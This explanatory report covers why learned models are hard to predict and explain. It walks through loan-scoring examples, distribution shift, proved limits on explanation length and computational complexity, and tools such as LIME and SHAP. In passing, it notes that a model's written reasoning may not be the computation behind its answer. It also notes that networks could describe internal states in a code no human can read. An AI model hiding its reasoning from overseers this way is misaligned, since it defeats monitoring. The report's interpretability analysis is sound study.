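# Why Machine-Learning Algorithms Are Hard to Predict and Explain, and What That Means for Public Safety

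## What does it mean to predict or explain a learned algorithm?

A machine-learning algorithm is a procedure that a computer has worked out from examples to turn input data into a score, a label, an action or a piece of text. Banks use these algorithms to score loan applications, hospitals use them to analyse scans, and the large language models behind chatbots are machine-learning algorithms too. People who rely on these systems or are affected by their decisions commonly want to know why a system produced a given result and what it will do next, but engineers often cannot tell them. How serious that is depends on what "explain" and "predict" mean, since each word covers several different tasks, some easy and some perhaps impossible.

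### From written rules to fitted numbers

In traditional programming, a person writes the rules step by step. In machine learning, people set the task and supply many examples, and the system works out the procedure from those examples, according to *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The result is called a learned model.

Take a lender that scores applicants on three features, a feature being one item of input information: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and years in the present job. The score is

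score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 3 × years in job

and the lender approves anyone who reaches 20. A clerk could have written that formula. In a learned model nobody does. A training program starts from arbitrary weights, computes scores for thousands of past borrowers, compares the scores with the record of who repaid, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors, again and again until the errors stop shrinking. The three weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that together fix its behaviour.

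An applicant with an income of 40, debts of 10 and two years in the job scores 20 − 8 + 6 = 18, and the lender refuses. We can answer most questions about the refusal from the formula. Debt lowered the score by eight points, and paying off £2,500 of it would have raised the score to 20. Another year in the job never lowers any applicant's score. But the formula doesn't show why debt should have a weight of 0.8 rather than 0.6, because that number only sums up what happened to earlier borrowers.

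A neural network repeats the weighted sum many times. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to it (commonly setting negative values to zero), and passes the result to another layer of units with their own weights. Income enters every unit of the first layer, so no single weight determines its effect. The effect of an extra thousand pounds depends on which units it lifts above zero, and that depends on all the other features. Neural networks often have millions of parameters, and large language models have billions. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion.

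Having a model's code therefore explains little about how it reaches its results. Much the same short program can run a network that scores loans and one that sorts photographs, because the difference between them is in their parameters. Anyone with the file can print the parameters, but will learn almost nothing from them. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes an engineer's 1999 judgement that inspecting a network's weights generally yields little explicit information about why it produced a result. This is called opacity, meaning that people cannot follow the model's reasons even with full access to its code and parameters. The phrase "black box" covers both opacity and secrecy, but they are different problems. If a company keeps a simple formula as a trade secret, publishing the formula would be enough to let people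 understand it.

Opacity comes in degrees and can have sources other than learning. MIRI notes that a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by probabilities, may be no clearer than a large neural network if it has hundreds of nodes that match no human concept. It also asks how easy a logical system with 100,000 rules would be to understand. Turing (1950), a mathematician and a founder of computer science, already allowed for a machine that works even though its builders, having relied largely on experiment, cannot satisfactorily describe how.

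### The refused mortgage

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom and the AI theorist Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because it deliberately withheld applicants' race from the algorithm, and that this was part of why it adopted the system. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. Someone then submits ten genuine applicants whom a separate human panel judged equally qualified, and the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

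If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" this happens. With a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple questions, an auditor might discover that the model uses address information against people who were born in or once lived in mostly poor districts. Address would then be a proxy, or stand-in, for race.

The case is invented, so it is not evidence about real lenders. It is useful because the bank already knows what went into the algorithm and, from the ten test applications, what comes out. The bank can therefore detect the disparity without an explanation. But it doesn't know how the algorithm produces that disparity, so it can neither answer the applicant nor tell what to repair.

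Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that algorithms ought to be "transparent to inspection", and that those which take over social functions should also be "predictable to those they govern". They compare this predictability to the legal principle of *stare decisis*, under which judges follow precedent whenever possible. This lets people sign contracts knowing how courts will enforce them. An engineer may find the principle perverse, because it ties the future to the past while methods keep improving. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that the law's job is to give citizens a predictable setting in which to arrange their own lives, not necessarily to optimise society.

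Inspection is useful to an auditor who has access to the system and asks about decisions already made. The applicant has no access and needs predictability, because she wants to know before she applies whether clearing a debt will help. A lender that refits its model every month on fresh data may make it more accurate each time and still leave her unable to plan. The comparison with precedent is imperfect in one respect. Courts publish reasons with their rulings, and lawyers predict the next ruling largely from those reasons, so explanation and predictability tend to occur together in law, but they often do not with learned models.

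### Explaining a decision, explaining a model

In this report, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, or of how it behaves in general, that is short enough for a person to use. The Royal Society calls the first kind "local" and the second "global". Someone who wants to contest a refused loan will usually want a local explanation, while developers may need a global one to tell where the system is likely to perform well or badly.

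Local accounts take several forms. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, as with the £2,500 of debt above. People tend to ask why one decision was made rather than another, which this kind of explanation answers. A feature attribution assigns a number to each feature's contribution to the output, such as the eight points lost because of that debt. If a model is interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow directly, both can be read from its formula. For an opaque model, a separate method has to produce them after training, and they are called post-hoc explanations.

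With the three-feature score, the formula is the global account, and every local account follows from it. With a neural network, even many local accounts may not provide a global one. Suppose the bank in the mortgage case had accurately told each refused applicant by letter that their previous address counted against them. No letter would mention race. Each applicant might find the reason odd, but only someone who compared a great many letters would see the pattern.

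An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a distinction that the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg made in 2020 between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. A letter that gives low income as the reason for a rejection may well satisfy an applicant who does have a low income, even though the model's output depended on her old address. The same problem arises when language models write out their reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the written steps can be a valid way to reach the answer without being the computation that produced it.

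An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but useless, like a printout of a model's 235 billion parameters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the subtler possibility that one network could describe another's internal state in words that let a third network recover that state, even though the words have become a code no human can read.

A reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but checking whether it is faithful to the model requires a test that the explanation could fail. One such test replaces the model's parameters with random numbers. If the explanation method still returns the same output, it was not describing the model. Passing such a test is limited evidence of faithfulness because results can vary across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats the validation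 of faithfulness as an open problem.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the model, not the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers two models that track a phenomenon equally well, only one of which shares its structure. Both can have faithful explanations, so no combination of accuracy and faithfulness can identify the model that shares the structure. For example, a diagnostic model might be accurate because it relies on the source of its images, if one clinic happened to send most of the sick patients. A faithful explanation would report that dependence, but recognising it as a fault requires medical knowledge.

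### Predicting without running every case

Predicting a learned algorithm means saying in advance how it will behave on inputs on which nobody has run it. In a weaker sense every learned model is predictable, because anyone who has the model and the input can run it and look at the output. Turing saw that prediction in the stronger sense is hard even for machines whose rules are fully known. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to decide what to expect. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise us rests on the false assumption that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at the same moment. He had also set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to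 predict its reply to an untried number. Trying every sixteen-figure number at two seconds each would take more than 500 million years.

A model's error rate is much easier to predict than a single output. The lender sets aside 10,000 past loans, runs the model on them, and counts 300 mistakes. If future applicants resemble the past ones, it can expect about three mistakes per hundred, even without understanding the model at all. But it does not learn which applicants those will be. An applicant can learn almost nothing about her own result from the error rate, so the model may be unpredictable to her even if it is quite predictable to the lender.

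Much of the risk comes from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which deals with military systems, warns that AI can perform extremely well on data similar to its training set but falter in new environments, whereas mechanical systems typically fail in repeatable ways.

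Watching the system for longer in the old conditions may not help predict what it will do in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows why with a small medical example. A system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among ordinary patients, A gives a good outcome in 40% of cases and B in 60%, and the system has learned these effects precisely. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at an improved level. The paper describes two internal models of the disease that agree on everything anyone could observe among the ordinary patients but differ for the new ones. In one model, A succeeds in 20% of cases and B in 80%, so the system should stay with B. In the other, A succeeds in 80% and B in 40%, so it should switch to A. An observer who has seen only the system's past behaviour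 cannot know which model it has internalised.

They call a system weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The medical system is neither. What an observer can rule out depends partly on how common the new condition was in the old data. The argument assumes a competent system that always picks what it expects to work best, and without that assumption even more decisions would remain possible. It also applies only to observers who see just the system's behaviour. Someone who could read its internal model would know which treatment to expect, which is a strong reason to want explanations as a safety measure.

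### Where the two come apart

Most people treat understanding a system and being able to predict it as much the same thing. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most mentioned prediction without being prompted. Turing distinguished between the two, because he thought the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it but might still predict its behaviour to some extent.

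The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, understood how it worked but could not predict its individual moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the programmers could not store a good move for every position, because there are far too many positions and because moves chosen by people who were not champions would not have beaten one. Instead, they wrote a procedure that traced the consequences of moves more accurately than they could themselves. They could no longer foresee how it would reply to a particular attack on its king, but they could still be justifiably confident that its moves would tend towards won positions. Its moves were hard to predict because the programmers could not do the calculation in their heads, rather than because the method was opaque to them, as it is with neural networks.

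Their confidence also had unusually firm support, because chess has fixed rules and an undisputed definition of winning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly but assures everyone that the design is very safe. They think this may be the only kind of guarantee possible for a system that works across many unforeseen problems, and they ask for some way to tell a trustworthy assurance from mere hope. Chess provides a way to do this, but mortgage lending does not obviously provide one, because people disagree about what a good outcome is.

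A model's output can, however, be exactly repeatable even when nobody knows why the model produces it. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times, asking it to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They set the model to always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of one), so the answers should have been identical, but they got 80 different ones. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order gives slightly different sums. Once the engineers made the order independent of the batch, all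 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for training, with two independent runs producing identical curves.

The engineers could thus explain the variation completely and remove it, but that still doesn't explain why the model favours Queens. Predicting that the same request will produce the same output is also the weakest kind of prediction, because changing one word makes the request an untested case.

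It is also possible to forecast a model's behavior on untried cases without explaining it. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) ran a language model with 7 billion parameters ten times on each of many prompts, and ten times on each version of a prompt with a piece removed. They then trained copies of the model to estimate, from a single written-out attempt, how often the original model would repeat its answer and which pieces of the prompt the answer depended on. On problems in mathematics, logic and fact-checking, the estimates were more accurate than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two leading commercial models that worked from the same text, and took less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computing effort. But the forecaster is also a neural network and gives no reasons for its estimates, so anyone who relies on it has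 two opaque models instead of one. It is also subject to distribution shift. To use it on a type of problem absent from its training, Levy and colleagues had to train it further on problems of that type, for up to 600 steps.

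## What limits on explanation have been proved?

Many of the difficulties with explaining learned models are practical. For example, nobody has found a good way to read a large network's parameters, but one may exist. A few limits, however, have been proved mathematically. Some of the proofs concern whether a short explanation can match everything a model does, and others concern how long a computer would need to find such an explanation. All of them use exact definitions, so how much they matter for real systems depends on how well those definitions fit what people want from an explanation.

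### How many models have a short description?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. The lender's three-feature score has low complexity because a program for it needs only three weights, a threshold and a few instructions. If a function follows no pattern, its shortest program is about as long as a list of the outputs for every input, so its complexity is high.

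The choice of programming language changes the measure by at most a constant. A program written in one language will run in another if it comes with a translator, and the translator is the same length for every program. A language could have a one-letter name for a particular huge network, which would make that network look simple, but the translator would have to contain the network.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to set limits on explanation. He treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function that approximates the first and is simple enough for people to follow. A function is simple enough if its complexity is at most k bits, for whatever k a person can manage. Programs are strings of zeros and ones, so we can count the short ones. Seven programs have at most 2 bits: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and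 11. In general, 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 programs have at most k bits. Each program computes at most one function, so at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have a complexity of k bits or fewer.

Almost no classifier on 20 yes/no features has a page-long description that is right about every case. If a model approves or refuses loans based on 20 such features, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible applicants. A model could approve or refuse each one independently, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible classifiers. A page of roughly 250 words has about 1,500 characters, or 12,000 bits at eight bits per character. At most 2^12,001 − 1 classifiers have an exact description of 12,000 bits or fewer, which is fewer than one in 2^1,036,575.

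Allowing an explanation some errors hardly helps. Rao argues that if we pick a classifier at random, every short explanation of it will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Any one explanation will agree with a random classifier on about half the inputs, just as guesses would match about half of a series of coin tosses. The chance of agreeing on three-quarters of the million inputs is so small that even 2^12,001 explanations are very unlikely to include one that does. Rao states this result for explanations of up to nearly 2^20 bits, but that limit is too high. An explanation of 600,000 bits could list the right answers for 600,000 applicants and guess "no" for the rest, making it wrong on only about 21% of the total. His argument works up to about 189,000 bits, so it still covers the page-long explanation.

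### A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

For particular models, as opposed to random ones, Rao proves what he calls the complexity gap theorem. If an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a constant, the two disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's program would also be a program for the model. The model's complexity could then be no higher than the explanation's, which contradicts the assumption. The shortest perfect explanation of a model is therefore exactly as long as the shortest program for the model itself.

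This nearly restates the definition, and the conclusion is weak, although Rao builds a theorem about regulation on it. With 20 features, an explanation could be right about all but one of 1,048,576 applicants and still satisfy the theorem. That one applicant might not even be possible, such as someone under 25 who has been in the same job for 30 years. Rao also derives a lower bound on the error, but only for the single worst input. For a yes/no model, every disagreement is equally bad, so the bound doesn't show how often the explanation is wrong.

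It is also impossible in general to calculate how complex a model is, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every function (the length of the shortest program that computes it). The size of a model's parameter file gives only an upper limit. Qwen3-235B's 235 billion parameters take up 3.76 trillion bits at 16 bits each, but a much shorter program might behave in exactly the same way.

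Explanation looks harder still for continuous features, such as income. Rao considers smooth functions, whose outputs change no faster than some fixed rate as the inputs change. One way to describe such a function is to divide each feature's range into steps and record one value for each resulting cell. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most the distance between those inputs, and we tolerate an error of 0.1. Two features then need 8 × 8 = 64 cells, and twenty need 23^20, which is more than 10^27.

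But this size applies to only one way of writing the description. A weighted sum of 20 features is just as smooth, and 20 weights describe it. Rao also states a matching lower bound for every smooth function. That bound cannot be right as stated, because a constant function is smooth and a single number describes it exactly.

Explaining one decision at a time avoids some of these difficulties. Rao proves that, for any limit on length, the best explanation of a model's behaviour near one input has a worst-case error no greater than that of the best explanation for all inputs. This is unsurprising, since the global explanation can also be used locally. He also claims that the length a local explanation needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the region it covers.

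His proof of that claim works where a single number fits the whole neighbourhood. The refused applicant scored 18 on the three-feature formula, in which each £1,000 of income changes the score by half a point, so "18, give or take one" is correct for everyone who differs from her only by up to £2,000 of income. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the region into pieces with one number for each, but leaves the space needed to store those numbers out of the total. Even where the proof works, the explanation is just the number 18. It is short and accurate to within a point, but the applicant can't learn from it why she scored 18 or how she could reach 20.

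### Performance, length and complete faithfulness

Rao's theorem applies equally to good models and bad ones. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring performance into the calculation, and they allow for systems such as language models, which give each possible output a probability. Their main result is an inequality. Without its logarithmic term and its constant, it is

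average log-perplexity + average length of explanation ≥ average conditional complexity of the correct output

with everything in bits. Perplexity is one divided by the probability that the model gave to the correct output. A model that gave it a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 and a log-perplexity of 3 bits, and a model that was certain of the correct output has a log-perplexity of zero, so lower is better.

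An explanation's length is its number of characters times the bits per character, which is seven for plain English text. Each explanation covers the model's behaviour on one input and must be completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang use this term to mean that a fixed program could compute the probability of every possible output from the explanation, to any precision.

Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. It is tiny for a task like copying the input. Listing the telephone numbers of everyone in a named town has a large conditional complexity because the program has to contain the numbers.

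The inequality holds because a good model with a faithful explanation could be used to compress the correct outputs. Someone who has the explanation can compute the probability the model gives each output. They then need only a short code to identify the correct one, and Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a standard technique, gives each output a code about as long as its log-perplexity. The explanation and the code make up a program that produces the correct output, so together they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. The logarithmic term covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends, and the constant covers the decoding software.

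Suppose that the correct answer to a question has a conditional complexity of 1,000 bits. If a completely faithful explanation of the model takes 200 bits, and if we ignore the constant, the log-perplexity must be at least 785 bits, so the model gave the correct answer a probability of at most about 1 in 2^785. If the model gave it a probability of 1/8, the explanation must take at least about 977 bits, or about 140 characters.

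From the inequality Suzuki and Wang derive what they call a quadrilemma, which is a set of four conditions that cannot all hold:

- The environment is complex, in the sense that correct outputs have a high conditional complexity.
- The model performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

The proofs assume that an interpretable explanation must be short, because people can read and remember only so much. They need no fuller definition of interpretability. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would read about 4 billion bits in a year. The record for memorising the digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters, at eight bits each, takes up 56 billion bits, which would take 14 years to read. Its parameters and code are a completely faithful explanation, but one too long for anyone to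 use. A long text can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, but then a short program can replace it.

Developers usually can't simplify the environment and don't want a worse model, so Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Complete faithfulness may still be possible where a simpler, less accurate substitute model is acceptable.

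### How far the length results reach

The counting argument covers all possible classifiers, but training does not choose among them at random. A network with 20 inputs, one layer of 50 units and a single output has 1,101 parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 17,616 bits, less than 2% of the roughly one million bits needed to describe a typical classifier on 20 features. Every classifier this network can represent is therefore among the rare compressible ones, and the counting argument does not rule out a page-long explanation of it. Real inputs also occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Rao himself shows that if data with 1,000 features lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the length of the description needed for a smooth function on them grows with an exponent of 10, not 1,000.

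Suzuki and Wang's inequality does not assume that models are random, but the minimum explanation length it can set is limited by the length of the output. A program can always contain the correct output and print it, so the conditional complexity can exceed the output's length by no more than a constant. A mortgage decision is a single bit, so the inequality requires practically nothing of the explanation. For a 500-word answer, it can require at most an explanation about as long as the answer, which would take about two minutes to read. An explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as one for any single input, up to a constant, but the same limit applies to that bound. The bound could exceed what a person can read only if outputs were very long, such as images with millions of pixels, or if the model's internal states were counted as part of the output, as Suzuki and Wang allow.

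The parameter file is one faithful explanation, and it is 56 billion bits long. The theorem does not show that the shortest faithful explanation is anywhere near that long. The shortest may well be far longer than the theorem's bound, but showing that would require a different proof.

Whether the four conditions conflict for a long output depends largely on why the output is complex. If the correct output is a record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the best possible model gives every sequence a probability of 1 in 2^1,000. Even this model has a log-perplexity of 1,000 bits, and "a fair coin, tossed 1,000 times" is a completely faithful explanation. The conditions don't conflict in any important way here, because no model could do better. If the correct output is instead one fixed, patternless string of 1,000 bits, a good model has to give that string a probability close to 1, and the explanation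 has to contain practically the whole string. Suzuki and Wang use a fixed string like this to show that their bound can exceed the part due to randomness by any amount.

The inequality is therefore most restrictive for tasks that require many arbitrary but fixed facts. Suzuki and Wang expect language to be complex in this way, because text generation did not work well before large models. They present this as a hypothesis, since there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real environment.

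Complete faithfulness is also more than most people need. An explanation that put the probability of one output at 0.3 would fail the definition if the model's exact value were 0.3001. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they have no measure of partial faithfulness, so their result does not show how long an explanation must be to be right 99% of the time. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off £2,500 of debt would have reversed the decision to refuse her needs only one true statement about the model. Neither theorem rules that out, because the statement does not have to reproduce the model's outputs on all inputs.

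A short description can also be hard to understand. Rao equates the complexity of a function with the least mental effort needed to understand it, but a compressed file is shorter than the original text and much harder to read. Turing's program on the Manchester computer, which replied to numbers, was also short. Its code would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but a reader might still have to run it to find out how it replies to a new number.

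### The work of finding a reason

Answering even a simple question about a model may take an enormous amount of computing, even for people who have the whole model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is to answer several such questions for models with yes/no features and outputs.

Imagine a lender that uses the score

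score = 3 × steady job + 2 × owns home + 1 × savings − 4 × past default

where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that approves anyone who reaches 3. An applicant owns her home but has no steady job, no savings and no past default. She scores 2, and the lender refuses.

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of the applicant's features that guarantees that decision, whatever the other features are. "No steady job and no savings" is a sufficient reason for this refusal, because nobody with those two features can score more than 2. "No steady job" is not enough, because someone without a job who has a home, savings and no default scores 3, which is enough for approval. All four features together are always a sufficient reason, but they are useless as an explanation, so the aim is to find the smallest sufficient reason.

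Barceló and colleagues also consider the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision, which is the question a counterfactual explanation answers. Here the number is one, since having savings would bring the applicant up to 3. Another question is how many of the applicants who share certain features the model approves. The model approves one of the eight possible applicants without a steady job.

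Computer scientists compare such questions by sorting them into classes. A yes/no problem is in the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check that quickly, even if finding the proof takes very long. "Can changing at most five features reverse this decision?" is in NP, because anyone who has the right changes can run the model with them and confirm that the decision reverses.

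A yes-or-no question is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. "Is this set of features a sufficient reason for the decision?" is in coNP because a single applicant who has those features and gets the opposite decision proves that the answer is "no".

Deciding whether a sufficient reason with at most five features exists can be harder than either. Naming the right five features does not by itself give a quick proof, because someone must still show that every applicant who shares them gets the same decision. Problems of the form "there is a choice that works for every case" belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes with P at the bottom and NP and coNP on the first level.

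A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. Computer scientists widely believe that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. Nobody has proved this, but the results on hardness assume it. Counting problems, such as finding the number of approved applicants, have their own class, #P, which computer scientists believe is even harder.

Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees, perceptrons and multilayer networks. A perceptron is a weighted sum with a threshold, like the lender's score.

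| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k changes reverse the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Complete for the second level |
| How many applicants with these features does the model approve? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

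Multilayer networks are the hardest, or tied for hardest, on every question, which supports the common belief that they are less interpretable. Neither decision trees nor perceptrons are consistently harder than the other. In a decision tree, the features on the branch that an applicant followed are always a sufficient reason, so an auditor can simply read them off. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is difficult, because it may be a combination of features that no single branch shows. In a perceptron, a computer can find the smallest one by ranking the features by how strongly each contributes to the decision, then taking them from the top until the set is sufficient. For the refused applicant, this method selects the lack of a job first and the lack of savings second.

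Counting is easy for trees and hard for perceptrons, though less hard for perceptrons than the table suggests. It becomes easy if the perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, and a fast method can approximate the count to any chosen accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can do the same for multilayer networks.

Questions about neural networks can be hard to answer because networks can encode logical puzzles. A unit that multiplies its input by −1 and adds 1 turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which is a logical "not". A unit that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is a logical "and". Combining such units gives a network for any logical formula. A general method for answering questions about networks would therefore solve every puzzle that such a formula can express, including ones nobody knows how to solve quickly.

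A few layers are enough for this, so the classes in the table do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues used a finer theory, which treats the number of changed features as a small separate quantity, and found that the question about reversing a decision is harder for some networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. That result depends on a further unproved assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights.

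Similar difficulties arise in explaining how a network works internally. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of internal units and connections responsible for a particular behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of this search are intractable for multilayer networks, and that many remain intractable even when an approximate answer would be enough. It also identifies more modest versions that a computer can solve efficiently.

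### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, so a hard problem may still be easy when it is small. With 20 yes/no features, a computer can check a proposed sufficient reason by running the model on at most 1,048,576 applicants. It can find the smallest sufficient reason by testing every set of features on every possible applicant with the same values for those features, which takes 3^20 runs, or about 3.5 billion. This works for every classifier on 20 features, including the vast majority that have no page-long description. With 100 features, the same search would take more than 10^47 runs.

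The results also concern the worst case. A problem is NP-complete if some instances are as hard as anything in NP, and the proofs construct such instances by building networks around difficult puzzles. Training on loan records may never produce a network like that. Barceló and colleagues name the focus on worst cases as a limitation, and suggest looking for features of models that better predict how hard they are to interpret in practice. But the theorems don't show that trained networks are easy to explain either. Experiments would have to test that, and the answer may differ from one network to another.

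The problem can also become much easier if we look for a sufficient reason with no superfluous features instead of the smallest one. A computer starts with all the applicant's features and removes them one at a time, putting a feature back if the rest are not sufficient without it. For trees and perceptrons, each check is fast and one pass through the features is enough. For a multilayer network, each check is itself a coNP-complete problem, so the method works only on networks that programs for proving network properties can handle.

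The result comes with a guarantee, but the order in which the computer removes features affects which reason it finds. Suppose another applicant has no steady job, no home, no savings and a past default. The default alone is a sufficient reason, because nobody with a default can score more than 2. But if the computer removes the default first and the missing home second, it ends with "no steady job and no savings". That reason also contains nothing superfluous and is just as faithful to the model, but it would give the applicant a different idea of what stands in her way.

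## What do the explanation tools in everyday use reveal?

Finding a guaranteed reason for a neural network's decision can take more computing than is feasible, so the tools that developers use every day don't offer that guarantee. They run the model on some altered inputs, or measure how its output changes around one input, and summarise the results in a few numbers or a sentence. These tools work on almost any model, but it is less clear what people can safely conclude from the summaries.

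A loan score with two features is enough to compare three of these tools. Suppose the score is

score = income × years in present job

with income in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 100. The features interact, because an extra year adds more to the score of someone with a high income. An applicant who earns 40 and has two years in her job scores 80, and the lender refuses.

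### Three explanations of one refusal

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single case. The program makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that resemble her most, and fits a weighted sum to the results. If the copies are spread evenly around her, it arrives at

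score ≈ 2 × income + 40 × years − 80

This is exact for the applicant herself. For someone who earns 41 and has three years in the job, it gives 122 instead of 123, but for someone who earns 60 and has five years, it gives 240 instead of 300. With text, the altered copies lack some of the words, and with images, some patches are grey. The user has to decide how similar the copies must be to the original. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different answers. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of the method's many variants, lists this among the method's main weaknesses.

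Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among her features, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among the players. Suppose the reference is a typical customer of a small-town branch, who earns 30, has five years in the job and scores 150. We replace the customer's features with the applicant's one at a time and record how much each replacement changes the score. Because the features interact, these changes depend on the order of replacement, so we try both orders and average each feature's changes.

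| Order | Effect of income | Effect of years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 200 − 150 = +50 | 80 − 200 = −120 |
| Years first | 80 − 60 = +20 | 60 − 150 = −90 |
| Average | +35 | −105 |

The two averages are the attributions, and they add up to −70, the difference between 80 and 150. For a model with M features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

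where the sum covers every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both weights are one half. With 20 features there are more than a million values of v, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

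If the lender instead compares her with a typical customer of a city branch, who earns 60, has one year in the job and scores 60, the same calculation gives −30 for income and +50 for years. Her income now counts against her instead of in her favour, although neither she nor the model has changed. Both answers are correct, because she earns more than the small-town customer and less than the city one.

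In practice the reference is usually an average over many past cases. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score has three desirable properties, such as attributions that add up to the model's output. But their proof assumes that the function v has already been chosen, so it doesn't settle which reference group a lender should use or how to fill in the missing features. If each missing feature is drawn independently, the result can be an impossible applicant. Drawing only realistic combinations avoids this, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses because that feature tends to accompany one it does use.

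To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the nearest input that would get the opposite decision and reports the difference. Our applicant would reach 100 with £10,000 more income or with six more months in her job. Which of these is "nearer" depends on how many pounds the developer treats as equivalent to a month. Running the model once would check either claim. But each claim covers only that exact change, and with an opaque model the lender might approve her at an income of £50,000 and refuse her at £51,000.

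### What an attribution reveals about a change

The applicant may want to know whether earning more would help, and a hospital may want to know whether its model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions can answer such questions. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

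- A method is complete if the attributions always add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference group.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one.

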